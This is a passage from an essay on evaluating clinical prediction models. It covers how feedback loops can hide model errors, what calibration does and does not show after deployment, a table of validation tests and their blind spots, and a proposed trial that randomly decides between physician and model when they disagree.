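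A calibration check would reveal a change here, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survive. But the hospital might respond by updating the model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose lungs have failed. A model gives stem-cell transplant patients a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves the machine for patients above 10%, so the transplant patients don't get it and die. When developers retrain the model on the new records, it gives such patients a 0% chance. Even if the machine later improves, nobody finds out that it could now save them.

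The same problem can arise when physicians make predictions without a computer. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients in a coma whose doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support. The patients' deaths then seem to confirm the predictions, so mistaken ones go undetected.

Conversely, a helpful model can appear inaccurate. If physicians give fluids to every patient a model predicts will have dangerously low blood pressure, and the fluids work, its correct warnings will look like false alarms. Something like this happened in the Taiwanese trial, where 23% of flagged patients died without the alerts and 16% died with them. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might conclude that the network had begun to overestimate risk, and turn it off.

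van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result about calibration. If a model is well calibrated on old records and remains so after physicians start to use it for treatment decisions, then either it hasn't changed anybody's treatment or it has changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. So good calibration is a sensible requirement before a model goes into use, but afterwards a perfect record would mean that the model was useless for those decisions. Their proofs cover a simple situation, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everybody or nobody. In their simulations, the harmful pattern appeared with quite ordinary treatment effects.

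They recommend trials that randomly assign which caregivers have access to the model and then compare their patients' outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues agree but warn that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A hospital could also keep running the model silently for a small, randomly chosen group of patients, as in Taiwan, to continue measuring its accuracy without the effects of its alerts.

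### What each test leaves open

| Test | Error it rules out | Error it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A label that doesn't depend on physicians' habits | Taking skill at predicting a flawed record for skill at recognising disease | Information that comes from physicians' own actions |
| Predictions from before the clinician acted | Taking the physician's orders for the model's discovery | Suspicions that left earlier traces in the record |
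| External validation | Shortcuts that work at only one hospital | Shortcuts that both hospitals share |
| Calibration by subgroup | A regular error for a group that someone thought to check | Errors in groups that are too small or that nobody checked |
| Swapping physicians' predictions between identical patients | Concluding that physicians add nothing because they are less accurate overall | Whether their information is good enough to justify overriding |
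| The model's scores among patients whom physicians judged alike | Taking what physicians already knew for extra knowledge | Doubts that physicians didn't record |
| Testing a random sample of untested patients | Assuming that physicians were right, or wrong, to leave them untested | Whether finding the disease helps the patient |
| A randomised trial of access to the model | Taking accuracy for benefit | Why patients benefited, and who was right when physician and model disagreed |

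### Letting chance decide who prevails

A trial that gives only some physicians access to the AI can't show whether the physician or the model was right when they disagreed, because physicians choose which recommendations to follow. If patients do well after an override, the physician may have detected an error, or she may tend to override when the patient is in little danger. A hospital could remove this ambiguity by randomly choosing whose judgment to follow when the two disagree.

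In one possible trial, the physician would record her decision and how sure she is without seeing the model's decision. If the two agreed, care would go ahead as usual. If they disagreed, a computer would pick one at random. Assessors who didn't know which decision was followed would later record an outcome whose measurement doesn't depend on either decision, such as death or a heart attack within 30 days. If the decision were whether to order a heart test, patients for whom only the physician or only the model recommended it would have an even chance of getting it, so the results would also show what happens to patients whom physicians would have left untested.

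This design needs fewer patients than a trial that randomises everyone, because the choice between physician and model makes no difference when they agree. Suppose they disagree about 36% of patients, as in the worked example, and 3% of those patients have a serious outcome if the physician's decision is followed and 2% if the model's is. The trial would need about 7,600 disagreements, or about 21,000 patients in all. If the hospital randomised all patients and compared all their outcomes, it would need about 59,000.

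The hospital couldn't ethically randomize every disagreement. If a patient has just said that she takes her husband's blood thinners, no physician should give her a drug that could make her bleed just because the trial randomly assigned her the model's recommendation. The design therefore suits decisions in which both options are accepted practice, and physicians would need a veto for the rest. Vetoes would remove the broken-leg cases, in which physicians are most likely to be right, so the trial would tend to make physicians look worse than they are. The researchers should count the vetoes and report those patients' outcomes separately.

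Physicians might also become careless if they knew that the model could overrule them, or they might learn to guess its recommendations. And the trial would miss patients whom the physician and the model both misjudged. To find them, the hospital could test a small random sample of the patients whom both classified as safe.

The physician's recorded confidence would allow a direct test of whether she can detect the model's errors. If patients do better under her decision when she was sure of it, and better under the model's when she was not, she can tell, at least roughly, when to override the model. If the model's decisions lead to better outcomes by the same margin however sure she was, her confidence is no guide to its errors. The hospital could make the same comparison for disagreements in which she named a fact missing from the record, and for particular groups such as patients with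 pacemakers.
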